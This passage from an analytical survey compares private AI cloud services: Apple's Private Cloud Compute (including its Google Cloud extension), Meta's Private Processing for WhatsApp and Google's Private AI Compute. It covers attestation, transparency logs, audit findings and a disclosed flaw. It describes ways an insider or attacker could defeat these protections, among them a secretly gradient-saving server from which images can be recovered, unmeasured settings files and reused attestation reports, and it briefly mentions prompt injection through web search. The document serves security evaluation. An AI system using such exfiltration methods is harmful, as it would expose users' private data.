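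Husain and Nguyen wrote two small server programs and ran them on their own machine with a simulated log and a simulated phone. Both programs processed a photograph and returned the same image, but one also secretly saved a gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust a model during training. Husain and Nguyen entered both programs' fingerprints in the log and sent 27 photographs to each program. The simulated phone accepted both programs, and the returned images matched byte for byte. The program that saved the gradient was at most 2.1 milliseconds slower, which no user would notice. When Husain and Nguyen removed that program's fingerprint from the log, the phone rejected the program, so the check worked.

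The saved gradient took up 48 kilobytes per photograph but contained a complete small copy of the image, 64 pixels on each side. Recovering it takes one division per value. In the simplest kind of network layer, each weight's gradient equals the input value multiplied by the gradient of a shared number called the bias. If a pixel has the value 0.6 and the bias gradient is 0.5, the saved weight gradient is 0.3, and dividing 0.3 by 0.5 recovers the pixel. The recovered pixels were off by at most 6 parts in 100 million.

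Husain and Nguyen don't claim that Apple trains on users' photographs, and their experiment leaves out much of Apple's protection. They approved the dishonest program themselves, whereas Apple would have to put the program's fingerprint in a public log and later publish the program, so a researcher might spot the extra computation. Their server could also write freely to its own disk, while a dishonest program on a real PCC server would have to get the data out through the few log fields Apple allows, or before a reboot erased it. Still, the experiment confirms that a phone's check is only as good as the code review behind it. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple switch off storage and outgoing connections for this task unless an independent reviewer has audited the need for them.

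### What researchers can inspect

Apple opened PCC to outside researchers in October 2024, after giving auditors and selected researchers early access. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can use its Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified version of the server software in a virtual machine. With it, researchers can list the releases in the log, check that the log is consistent, download the software, run it with demonstration models, and modify it to study the effects.

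Apple has also released source code for some important parts, under a license that limits its use. These include the code that produces and checks attestations and the program that filters what a server may log. For the rest, researchers must use compiled software. Apple normally encrypts two especially sensitive pieces, the Secure Enclave's firmware and the program that starts the machine, but it gives researchers unencrypted copies.

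Apple also pays for reports of flaws. These were the maximum rewards in October 2024:

| Kind of flaw | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Remote attack that runs the attacker's code with full permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote attack that reaches a user's request data outside the protected servers | $250,000 |
| Attack from a privileged position on the network that reaches request data or other sensitive information about the user | $150,000 |
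| Running code that attestation doesn't cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure through a configuration mistake | $50,000 |

The current amounts may differ. Waichulis (2026) reported in *Security Bite Podcast* on September 1 that Apple was making big changes to its reward program.

Researchers can inspect more of Private Cloud Compute than of almost any other AI service, but the work is hard. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned at the launch that a fully custom, proprietary system makes outside audits much more complex. Two years later, Dittmar and colleagues complained that researchers can't rebuild the software from source to confirm that it matches Apple's version, and that Apple strips out the labels that would make compiled code easier to follow. They had to work out how the device software behaves by watching its parts exchange messages.

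Researchers found that iPhones and Macs use the protocol that Apple published. They also sent PCC thousands of benchmark questions and saw no sign that earlier requests influenced later answers. A server with no memory would produce this result, but so would one that secretly kept copies of the requests.

The tokens didn't work quite as Apple had documented. Servers accepted a single-use token between two and five times. They also accepted single-use tokens alongside a long-lived token from another device, although Apple's documentation said they checked that the two were linked. And they didn't verify the signature on the long-lived token, although the published source code contains that check. Someone who had read only the source code would have wrongly concluded that the running system verified the signature.

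These three faults mostly weaken Apple's defenses against people who overuse the service. A fourth finding has more to do with privacy. Each single-use token comes with an extra value that links it to the long-lived token, so an attacker who controls a server could recognize several requests as coming from one device. Only the server that processes the request receives all the pieces needed for this, which limits the danger. Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings to Apple before publication. Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

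### The flaw CVE-2026-20685

A more serious flaw became public in 2026. Drinor Selmanaj, founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry, found it through the Virtual Research Environment, and Apple paid a $150,000 reward (Amir, 2026, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*). According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), an attacker could have planted files on a server as it started up and sent the server's operational data, including data about AI requests, to a machine outside Apple's control.

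The public record doesn't give an exact date for the repair. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the entry for this flaw in a shared public catalog of known security vulnerabilities, appeared on May 18, 2026. It lists PCC release 5E290.3 as the repaired version, so the repair came on or before that date, but it doesn't say when Apple installed the release. The entry lists every earlier release as affected, which might mean that the flaw dated from the launch in 2024. This is weak evidence, because companies sometimes fill in that field without tracing where a flaw began.

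Apple disclosed very little in the entry. It wrote that an attacker "in a privileged network position may be able to leak sensitive information", named the general type of programming error, and gave the version number of the fixed release. It didn't say what information was at risk or whether it had looked for past attacks. Sentry's much fuller account appeared on July 31, more than ten weeks later.

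No public evidence shows that the flaw affected any user. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, marked exploitation as "none" in the catalog entry on the day it appeared. This is mildly reassuring, but CISA had no obvious way to look inside Apple's servers. Apple might also struggle to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw, because its servers keep almost no logs. This protects users' privacy but leaves investigators little to examine after a break-in.

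The possible harm is also uncertain. CISA's assessment rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, meaning that an attacker could read data but not alter it. That is hard to reconcile with Sentry's account, in which the attacker writes files to the server. The reward is better evidence of the harm. It equals the 2024 maximum for an attacker on the network who reaches request data or other sensitive information about a user, so Apple probably took the threat to privacy seriously. Apple's servers are supposed to keep the text of requests out of their operational data, so the leak may not have included anything users wrote.

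### Does the find count for or against public inspection?

Selmanaj's find is good evidence that outside inspection can work. Selmanaj examined the server software on equipment anyone can buy, found a flaw that Apple's engineers had missed, and reported it. Apple fixed it before Sentry published the details. A researcher who suspected a similar mistake in OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers would have no copy of the software to test. The auditor for Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) report examined how servers get their certificates, which was unlikely to expose an error in their startup code.

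On the other hand, the discovery undermines any claim that the log proves users' data is safe. The flaw was in Apple's own approved software, so the software's fingerprint would have matched the log. If the flaw was there from the launch, it also survived more than a year of public access and review by two invited groups. Publishing the software also helps attackers study it, though a government or dishonest insider with access to Apple's internal network might have obtained a copy anyway.

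It's hard to judge from one flaw how many remain. Statisticians sometimes estimate an unseen total by comparing two independent searches. If one team finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is

10 × 8 / 4 = 20

When two teams search the same system for flaws, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate the total. If the estimate is 20 and the teams have found 14 between them, about 6 remain. This method doesn't work for PCC because Selmanaj and Dittmar's group looked at different parts of the system and their published findings don't overlap. Apple could help by publishing how many valid reports it receives each year and how often two researchers report the same flaw. If most new reports were duplicates, users would have a reason to think that researchers had found most of the serious flaws. On the present evidence, inspection has made PCC safer,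 and services that nobody can inspect probably have comparable flaws that nobody has reported.

### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centers. Apple sends the most demanding tasks there, such as complex reasoning and agents that use tools. Apple had worked with Google to build its new models using the technology behind Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* that the new Siri runs on a custom Gemini model and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Apple still uses its own servers (InfoQ, 2026), so a request may now be processed on the user's device, on an Apple server or in a Google data center.

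The servers at Google can't use the protections built into Apple's chips, so they rely on Intel processors with TDX, Google's Titan security chip, and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, which can encrypt data passing from one GPU to another.

Confidential computing normally treats everything outside the protected virtual machine as hostile and doesn't verify what software runs there. Apple decided this wasn't enough, partly because of side-channel attacks from elsewhere on the same computer. It therefore applies its rules on published software and administrator access to the whole machine, including the firmware and Google's host operating system. Separate processes handle incoming network data, and a dedicated virtual machine that accepts no outside input holds the keys.

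Apple also keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet. The ledger helps against attacks like TEE.fail, because an attestation key stolen from an Intel server elsewhere wouldn't belong to a listed machine. It is less useful against someone who can physically open a listed machine.

For components that could leak users' data if an attacker took them over, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent companies. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 10,000. But a person standing next to the server could attack both chips, so the failures might be related. Google makes one of the chips, Titan, and also runs the building. Requiring a second root should prevent Google from forging a report with Titan alone, but if that root is Intel's,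 the protection against Google's own staff is only as good as the Intel chip's resistance to physical attack.

Most public assurance about the new servers comes from the companies that built them. Google's Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) wrote that the platform meets Apple's goals for security, confidentiality and transparency. NVIDIA confirmed that its GPUs were in use. At a conference later that month, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented a scale for judging cloud AI, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 covers services that rely mainly on policies. Level 1 adds isolated, auditable servers that record what they load. Level 2 adds public transparency, anonymous access and non-targetability. Level 3 adds defenses against side-channel attacks and tampering with the hardware supply chain.

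The scale is useful because it separates protections that sales material tends to treat as one. A zero-retention promise without attestation would rank at Level 0. But Apple wrote the scale, and the top level closely matches the features Apple had just announced. Its claim to have reached that level needs independent confirmation, particularly since Apple had told users that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer. Apple gave no timetable for individual protections, so people who tried the preview couldn't know which ones already applied to their requests.

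### What Apple had delivered by December 2026

In June, Apple made several promises that outsiders could check against what it later published. As far as the public record shows, it had kept only some of them by early December.

| Promise for PCC on Google Cloud | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More technical detail at the June conference | Delivered in Krstić's keynote |
| An updated security guide | Expanded in July, but with no chapter named for Google Cloud |
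| Publication of all the software for inspection | No clear announcement that it had happened |
| Research tools, and access to live servers in a research mode | No clear announcement that either was available |
| The complete set of protections, after a summer of phasing in | No clear announcement that Apple had finished |

ConductAtlas compared the contents lists on the guide's front page before and after the July change. The new list covers agents, image generation, speech and the analysis of home security video, but its chapter on the hardware root of trust still describes "custom-built server hardware", which fits Apple's servers better than Google's. Apple changed the page slightly on August 14, and that version was still current on October 21, when ConductAtlas last captured it. Apple could have added material about Google inside a chapter without changing the front page. But in November,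 Husain and Nguyen still relied on the June announcement to describe the Google servers.

The easiest question to settle should be whether the software is public, because a researcher can compare the log with the published files. Phones are supposed to accept only logged software, so if the Google servers are handling requests under that rule, the log should contain fingerprints for them. If Apple also applied its original 90-day limit, it had until September 6 to publish software that it logged on the day of the announcement, June 8. Apple may have met that deadline without announcing it, but a short post listing the releases and where to find them would remove the doubt.

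The Virtual Research Environment imitates Apple's hardware on a Mac, so Apple would need something different for a machine that combines parts from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Many of the likely mistakes in such a machine are in the connections between the parts, where one chip has to check another. Researchers need live research servers to test those connections properly, because they can't do it with the files alone.

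### Where is a request processed?

A June 2026 post on Apple's developer forum, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, asked what evidence developers and users can get about where PCC processed a given request. It also asked whether the promise that even Apple can't reach the data holds equally on every vendor's hardware, and whether regulated customers could rely on requests staying in a particular region.

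In its June announcement, Apple said that the five requirements stay the same and that devices accept only software Apple has approved. This answers the question about vendors, at least as a statement of intent, but not the question about location. InfoQ reported that Apple and Google hadn't disclosed which Google Cloud regions were involved or how much capacity Apple had reserved. A German hospital whose rules require patient data to stay in the European Union would need to know the regions before letting its doctors use an app built on PCC.

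Attestation does little to prove where a server is, because a signed report identifies a machine's chips and software but not its country. Apple could add each server's region to its hardware ledger, and phones could then refuse servers outside the permitted region. The hospital would still depend on Apple and Google to record the locations honestly, and an auditor would have to visit the buildings to check. Restricting the region would also weaken non-targetability a little. If a region had only 100 servers, an attacker who wanted data from that region's hospitals would know which 100 to attack.

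The forum post also asked whether the same privacy guarantees apply when an app uses Apple's software framework to send a request to another company's model. Apple's PCC commitments cover servers that run software Apple has approved and logged. A developer who sends patients' data to another provider should assume that only that provider's promises apply, unless Apple states otherwise in writing.

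## Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, can't read them in transit, and an AI model on Meta's servers can't summarize them. In April 2025 Meta announced Private Processing, which lets users send chosen messages to a model inside trusted execution environments for summaries or writing help. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), sharing messages with the system "does not make them available to Meta, WhatsApp, or anyone else". Meta last revised this white paper on October 20, 2026.

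Meta's requirements, including non-targetability, closely resemble Apple's, but Meta built its system from AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which other companies can also buy. OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore probably face the same kinds of difficulties as Meta if they offered attestation on similar machines.

### How a summary request travels

Suppose the doctor is in a WhatsApp group with hospital colleagues and wants a summary of the unread messages. The steps below come from Meta's white paper and from *Security and Privacy Assessment* (2025), a review of the system by Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues for the security company NCC Group.

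1. The doctor taps a button, because Meta's servers can't start a summary themselves. The phone collects the text of the messages and the senders' names, and leaves out messages that have already disappeared.
2. The phone gets an anonymous token from Meta, which shows that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user. Meta signs these tokens blind, as Apple does, so it shouldn't be able to connect a token to the account that received it.
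3. The phone downloads Meta's public encryption keys from Fastly, a company that delivers web content for other firms.
4. The phone encrypts a connection request and sends it to a relay that Fastly runs. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. It removes the address and passes the rest to Meta's gateway, which checks the token and picks a protected machine by region and load.
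5. That machine sends back a report signed by its AMD chip. The phone checks the signature, the chip's patch level, and a random number that the phone chose for this connection. It also checks that Cloudflare, which keeps a log of Meta's software, has signed the fingerprint of each component, and that Meta hasn't withdrawn any of them.
6. The phone encrypts the messages so that only that machine can read them. A coordinating program passes them to a second protected machine, which runs the model, after the two machines have checked each other in a similar way. Another model checks the summary against Meta's content standards.
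7. The encrypted summary returns to the phone. The machines write no messages to storage, and Meta has switched off the lasting cache that many AI services use to save computation.

The tokens and the relay hide who is making a request, which makes it hard for an attacker to target a particular person. But an intruder inside the protected machine could probably work out whose chat it was, because the messages come with senders' names.

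Several outside companies have to stay honest for the design to work.

| Company | What it learns | What it could do if it conspired with Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Fastly | The phone's internet address, but not the messages | Help Meta work out who sent a request |
| Cloudflare | The fingerprints that Meta submits | Sign a fingerprint without listing it publicly |
| AMD and NVIDIA | Nothing about the request | Vouch for a machine that isn't genuine |

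Meta treats a conspiracy with its chip makers as out of scope.

Some of the models in the protected machines classify what users send, presumably to catch misuse. Meta says it can't see the results, or even how much data goes to these classifiers, which might reveal a result. This is stricter than OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert. But Meta's servers treat every request separately, so a harmful project spread over many conversations would be hard to detect. This limitation is a small concern for message summaries but a larger one for a general chatbot.

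### Cloudflare's log

Meta describes Cloudflare's record as "a simple log maintained by a third party" and not a Merkle tree, the structure behind many transparency logs. A Merkle tree condenses all the entries into one short value. A researcher who saved last month's value can use it to check whether anyone has changed or removed an older entry. Without a Merkle tree, users depend more on Cloudflare to keep the list complete. Trail of Bits, which Meta also hired to review the system, reported this reliance on one honest party as a finding of the lowest severity.

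Outsiders can check the public log against reports from users' phones. Cloudflare numbers its signatures in order, and WhatsApp users can turn on a report that records what their phone sent, which machines handled it, and the number on each signature. If a report showed one program under number 5,001 and the log showed a different one, a researcher would have evidence of an unlisted release. This works only if people turn on the reports, which are off by default, then export them and compare them with the log.

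Meta can also withdraw flawed software. It publishes a list of withdrawn components every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours. If a malicious server kept presenting an older list, a phone might accept a flawed release for up to about a day after Meta withdrew it.

### What had changed by October 2026

In April 2025 Meta said that the relay prevented Meta from knowing which user was connecting to which machine. The October 2026 white paper qualifies this claim for some features. The phone still uses the relay while the gateway chooses a machine, but the encrypted messages then go directly over Meta's own network, which may show Meta the user's internet address.

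Meta says it preserves non-targetability on this route by choosing machines at random, limiting retries and setting a minimum number of machines to choose from. It doesn't give that number, although the protection depends on it. Suppose an attacker controls one machine and can make a phone try three times. If the phone chooses at random from 20 machines each time, the chance that it reaches the attacker's machine at least once is

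1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

With 1,000 machines it would be about 0.3%. Publishing the minimum would let outsiders judge whether the direct route is nearly as safe as the relay.

Web search is a larger exception to the promise. To get current information, the model can send a search query unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, and it doesn't attach the user's identity. Users can see the exact queries and turn the feature off. Still, Meta could read up to 500 characters of a private conversation per prompt, which is enough to describe a colleague's unusual diagnosis.

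The white paper is inconsistent about whether prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, can expose data to outsiders. In the list of threats, Meta says it can't, because features built on Private Processing don't share data with anyone else. But in the pages on web search, Meta describes sharing data with search companies and says that the limit on queries reduces the risk from prompt injection. The first statement may date from before Meta added web search.

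Meta has extended Private Processing beyond message summaries. On May 13, 2026, it began rolling out Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its general AI assistant, according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) that "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". The company also planned Side Chat, which would answer questions about a WhatsApp conversation without interrupting it. In September, Pogorelec's *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026) reported that Private Processing was coming to the glasses, where it would protect personal data in storage as well as during tasks.

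If web search works in Incognito Chat as the white paper describes, the promise that nobody can read the conversation is too strong. Meta could instead say that nobody can read the conversation except for the search queries, which the user can inspect or switch off.

### The two reviews

Meta hired two security companies to examine the system in the first half of 2025, and gave both access to its code.

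| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 weeks | 115 person-days |
| Method | Design analysis, infrastructure tests and code review | Mostly code review, with some tests on development systems |
| Findings | 28: 8 high severity, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21 |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | None |
| Left open | 8, all low or informational | 5: 4 low, 1 informational |

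Trail of Bits' severity figures come from its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), and the count of fixes comes from its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Trail of Bits' report includes Meta's reason for leaving each unfixed issue open. CyberInsider (2026) reported that Meta had addressed all the issues before release, which is wrong unless explaining a decision not to fix an issue counts as addressing it.

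A finding rated "informational" can still matter. One concerned attackers who record encrypted traffic now to decrypt it once a quantum computer can. Most people wouldn't care if someone read a summary of their family chat in twenty years, but a hospital might care if someone read a summary of its messages.

Some of the NCC Group team's results favored Meta. The team read the code of the iPhone and Android apps and confirmed that only the user can start a request. It also confirmed that the servers don't keep users' data after processing, and a fingerprint check can't show either of these things.

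NCC Group highlighted three findings. Whoever controlled the hypervisor could have given a protected machine extra network connections, through which private data might have leaked. An attacker could have gone on indefinitely using an old software image with known flaws. And Meta supplied the relay's encryption keys, so it could have given phones altered keys and defeated the privacy protections. Trail of Bits reported a similar problem with the relay's keys, which could have revealed who sent a request, because a key that Meta gave to only one phone would identify that phone. Meta responded by having Fastly distribute the keys.

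### Four faults behind a valid attestation

In four of the faults that Trail of Bits describes in most detail, the doctor's phone could have received a genuine-looking attestation and sent the messages to a machine that didn't keep Meta's promise.

The first concerns settings files that the server loaded after computing its fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run extra code inside the protected machine, for example to copy every message. The fingerprint would still have matched the log, which defeated much of the log's purpose. Meta now restricts what the settings may contain and rejects dangerous ones.

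When a virtual machine starts, it reads hardware tables from the hypervisor that describe its attached devices. These tables weren't part of the fingerprint either, so someone who controlled the hypervisor could have described false devices and gained access to memory that held messages or keys. Meta added a custom program to the startup process that checks the tables, so tampering now changes the fingerprint.

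Patch levels matter because researchers have published ways to extract secrets from AMD chips with old firmware. WhatsApp used to check the patch level that the firmware itself reported, so a compromised chip could have passed by reporting a false one. The app now reads the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD and rejects anything below a minimum set in the app's code.

Finally, an attacker could have reused an attestation report. The report contained nothing specific to the phone's connection, so someone who broke into one protected machine could have stolen its report and keys, then presented them from a server anywhere. Every WhatsApp user who reached that server would have sent it messages, even if Meta had since repaired the original machine. The report now includes the random number that the phone chooses for each connection. Trail of Bits recommends that designers of such systems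 go further and tie the report to the whole opening exchange between the two sides.

Two of the other high-severity findings were also gaps in what the system verified. Phones couldn't tell a Meta server from a genuine AMD server that belonged to someone else, and the machines running the models didn't check the attestation of their own GPUs. According to the October 2026 white paper, Meta now logs the identities of its authorized machines, and a protected machine shuts down if its GPU fails the check.

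### What the reviews are worth

The reviews found serious faults before the public could use Private Processing. Meta had designed the system to resist its own staff, but reviewers still found several ways for an insider to defeat it. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same mistakes, so a provider that offers attestation without a published review deserves less trust than the technology alone would justify.

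The results don't suggest that the two companies were lenient, even though Meta paid them. They published eight high-severity findings and a list of risks that Meta chose to accept, which is far more than a SOC 3 report shows about Apple. However, Meta chose the scope, and NCC Group didn't examine services from Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or NVIDIA, or the outside software that Meta's code depends on.

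Two searches of the same system also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed, which Apple's published findings don't. heise's *Writing Help* adds the two lists together to get 49 vulnerabilities, but the titles suggest that at least four findings appear on both lists. If 14 did, the estimated total would be

28 × 21 / 14 = 42

The companies would have found 35 different flaws and missed about 7. If only 7 findings matched, the estimated total would be 84 flaws, with 42 found and 42 missed. Anyone with both reports could count the matches. The estimate would probably be too low, because two teams tend to notice the same obvious flaws. Many of the missed flaws would be minor.

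Reviewers also rate severity differently. NCC Group listed the missing expiry check on old software among its most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated what looks like the same problem informational. If a customer compared two AI services by their number of "high" findings, the result would therefore depend partly on how each reviewer assigns ratings.

The larger weakness of the two reviews is their age. NCC Group read the code as it stood at the start of its review and warned that the version at launch might differ. Meta now updates the base software image about once a week, so by early December 2026 it had probably released more than 60 versions since the two companies finished their reports. Incognito Chat also came after the reviews. Neither review can show that these changes were safe. A short follow-up review after each major feature would be more useful to users than another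 assessment of the original design.

The earliest users probably couldn't have read the NCC Group and Trail of Bits reports, because both are dated August 26, 2025, four months after Meta said the launch was weeks away. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) appeared on August 27. CyberInsider says Trail of Bits disclosed its findings on April 7, 2026, but heise linked both reports in its coverage of WhatsApp's writing help. The full Trail of Bits report may therefore have been available earlier, with a more readable account following in April.

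### How far outsiders can check the software

Meta promises to give "eligible researchers" the compiled software and to let them run it in conditions close to those of the real service.

Rebuilding the software from its source code is much harder. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible software images a high-severity problem because it limits what an outside reviewer can confirm. Meta had made progress by the time of Trail of Bits' later article, which still described full reproducibility as challenging. A researcher can therefore confirm that a server is running a particular compiled program, and study that program with some effort, but can't fully confirm that it came from the source code the two companies reviewed. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommended open source code and reproducible builds for every component.

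Meta doesn't release its models or system prompts (the standing instructions it gives the models), even to approved researchers, but it logs their fingerprints. A log entry should stop Meta from quietly giving one user a different prompt, but nobody outside the company can read the prompt. A prompt could, for example, instruct the model to leave certain topics out of summaries. That wouldn't break the privacy promise, but users would want to know about it.

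Timing also limits inspection. When an update contains a security fix that a supplier has asked Meta to keep secret, researchers may wait 90 days or longer to see the software. The base image is valid for only weeks. As with Apple's servers, a version could therefore handle messages and be replaced before any outside researcher could inspect it.

The phone app is a further problem because it checks the server's attestations. If it accepted a bad one, the server's protections would do little to protect users. Meta doesn't publish the app's source code, and calls the app publicly available because anyone can download the compiled program. In April 2025, Meta promised to publish source code for some components, including the code that verifies attestations. That code is a small part of the app and probably the most valuable part for outsiders to read.

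### Does the system protect users from Meta?

Some privacy advocates think no amount of review would be enough. dkg argues in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix* that confidential cloud computing has weak foundations, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and that anyone who wants AI in a private chat should at least run it on their own device. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are also doubtful about trusted execution environments on company servers, but less worried about AI features that run entirely on a phone.

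There is strong reason for doubt because Meta writes the app and the server software and controls the machines. NCC Group considered physical attacks improbable, partly because they needed custom tools and unusual skill. The TEE.fail attack made that view harder to defend two months after NCC Group's report. Like Apple's ledger, Meta's list of authorized machines doesn't help if the attacker can physically open one of the company's own servers.

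Meta's white paper says the system is meant to "preserve the same level of privacy" as end-to-end encryption and processing on the phone, but also that it uses different technology that needs different guarantees. The second statement is more accurate, because Private Processing makes messages readable on a machine at Meta and relies on several layers of hardware and software to keep Meta's staff away from them, whereas end-to-end encryption never gives Meta's machines a readable message. Private Processing is still considerably better than an ordinary AI service. If Meta itself were determined to spy, the system would mainly make the spying harder to hide, because Meta would need to attack its own hardware, put dishonest software in a log that others can read, or persuade another company to help.

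On-device AI would avoid the problem, but Meta built Private Processing for tasks that phones can't handle. The doctor can still opt out, since summaries are optional and a WhatsApp setting called Advanced Chat Privacy can keep a group's messages out of Meta's AI features.

### The plan to use Confer's technology

In 2026 Marlinspike, Confer's founder, announced a partnership with Meta. *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* (Muffett) quotes the plan to integrate Confer's privacy technology "so that it underpins Meta AI", while Confer stays independent. Marlinspike compared the partnership to earlier work with Meta that brought end-to-end encryption to WhatsApp. If the plan succeeds, Meta AI, which competes with ChatGPT and Claude, could offer confidential processing as a basic part of the service rather than only in a special mode.

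There is no public sign that the planned integration has shipped. Meta's May announcement attributes Incognito Chat to its own Private Processing, and neither the announcement nor the October white paper mentions Confer. In late November, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) described Confer as a service that Marlinspike still runs. It also reported his view that the large AI companies could build private services, but that ChatGPT and Claude aren't private now. Meta may be working on the integration or have used some of Confer's ideas without saying so.

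A private Meta AI would also have to decide how to handle misuse. Marlinspike objects to systems that score everything users do and send the worst cases to human reviewers, and would prefer to monitor the models for bad tendencies. Monitoring the models could catch an AI agent that ignores its instructions, but it would be less effective against a person who uses a well-behaved model for a harmful purpose.

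## Google's Private AI Compute

Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, so it depends on fewer outside companies than Meta does. On November 11, 2025, it announced Private AI Compute, which lets its Gemini models work on personal data that a phone would otherwise have to process itself. Yagnik (2025) wrote in *Private AI Compute* that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Google". The first features, for Pixel phones, included Magic Cue, which makes timely suggestions, and summaries of recordings in more languages.

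### From the phone to the chip

Suppose the doctor records a meeting about a patient on a Pixel phone and asks for a summary. The phone first needs an anonymous token. A Google server checks certificates that the manufacturer built into the phone, then signs the token with a blind signature, as Apple does, so that it can't recognize the token later. That server never receives the transcript.

The phone then connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly. Like Apple's, the relay hides the phone's internet address from Google. A frontend server checks the state of the phone and the app, and reads the transcript inside a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. It passes the text to a second group of protected servers, which choose a machine to run the model. After the model writes the summary, a third group checks it for copyrighted text and violations of Google's policies. Google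 designed the system to discard the user's data when the session ends.

The model runs on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which don't use AMD's protection. Google's technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), describes a hardened TPU platform with properties "comparable to a typical TEE". Nobody can open a command line on these machines, even in an emergency, and Google's Titan chip attests to the software they load. Apple requires two independent roots of trust for sensitive parts of its system on Google Cloud, whereas Google supplies the entire chain of trust for the TPU machines in Private AI Compute.

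### What the phone can check

The phone's software contains a public key for the service. The matching private key stays in Keystore, a Google system that holds keys and uses them on behalf of other programs. The frontend server can't read the doctor's transcript without Keystore, which uses the private key only for servers with a permit from Borg Prime. Borg Prime, which manages all the computing jobs in Google's network, issues the permit after checking the signed report from the AMD chip.

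The phone therefore learns that Google's internal systems approved the server, but doesn't approve it itself. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), the public report of NCC Group's review for Google, explains that as a result, Google could make Borg Prime issue a permit to an altered server that sent copies of users' data elsewhere. The only remaining protection would then be the relay, which would only make it harder to single out one person.

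| Question | What the phone or its owner could check at launch | What depended on Google |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a genuine Private AI Compute server? | Whether the server can use the expected key | Which servers Borg Prime and Keystore allow to use it |
| Which software is running? | Nothing beyond that key | Checks against Google's internal list of approved software |
| Can Google tell who is asking? | Little, since Google writes the phone's software too | Google and the relay company not pooling what they know |
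| Does anyone keep the transcript? | Nothing | Rules on logs, crash records and outgoing connections |
| Did the phone use the service? | A network log in the Pixel's settings | The log being complete |

Google published fingerprints of the server programs in a public ledger before using them. This gave outsiders a record, but a much weaker one than Apple's log, which iPhones check before they send anything.

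Anderson and colleagues defend the design. They argue that whoever builds an AI chip could build a leak into it, so users have to trust Google anyway, and relying on Borg Prime doesn't require them to trust anyone else. The known alternatives are to compute on encrypted data or to split the work among several companies so that none sees all of it. Anderson and colleagues estimate that running a modern model is millions to billions of times more demanding than the simple tasks these methods can handle. They also wrote that they knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had left out.

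No affordable design takes this power away from a chip maker. Apple also builds its own chips and could in principle use the same power. But a public log that every phone checks exposes some kinds of cheating, and Apple had been running one for more than a year. Google could reasonably have run one too.

The review's conclusion is more modest than Yagnik's promise. Anderson and colleagues judged that users get strong protection from malicious insiders, and that data would reach outsiders only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. Yagnik could accurately have promised protection from any Google employee acting alone, but "not even Google" was inaccurate.

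### What NCC Group examined

Ten NCC Group consultants began the work in April 2025 and spent 100 person-days on it. They spent 21 of those days on the overall architecture and 20 on the encrypted sessions between phones and servers and among the servers. They spent another 44 on the relay, the transparency log, the frontend server's code, crash records and outgoing connections, and the remaining 15 writing the public report.

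NCC Group found no high-severity faults at Google, but its review left out the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that runs the frontend and other servers. The platform's exclusion is important because Trail of Bits found some of its most serious faults at Meta in this kind of platform, such as settings files that the server loaded after computing its fingerprint.

Anderson and colleagues are fairly open about the limits of what they did examine:

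- Google controls outgoing connections with lists of permitted services, and the team reviewed more than 370 entries. Even if it had spent all 44 days of that stage on them, it would have had less than an hour for each. Some of the links Google supplied returned nothing. The lists also can't stop a deliberately malicious program, which could ignore them.
- To show that crashes don't save users' data, Google crashed three programs during a shared-screen session. The consultants didn't have permission to run the test themselves, and they relied on Google's statement that only those three programs handle raw user data.
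- They checked that the rules on administrators' access looked appropriate, but not that Google's machines enforce them.
- They did not review the transparency log's cryptography exhaustively. They also couldn't tell whether it covered some settings packages that might affect security.

One chapter of the report claims "full coverage" of its components and then describes several of these gaps. The summary's phrase, "reasonable coverage", fits better.

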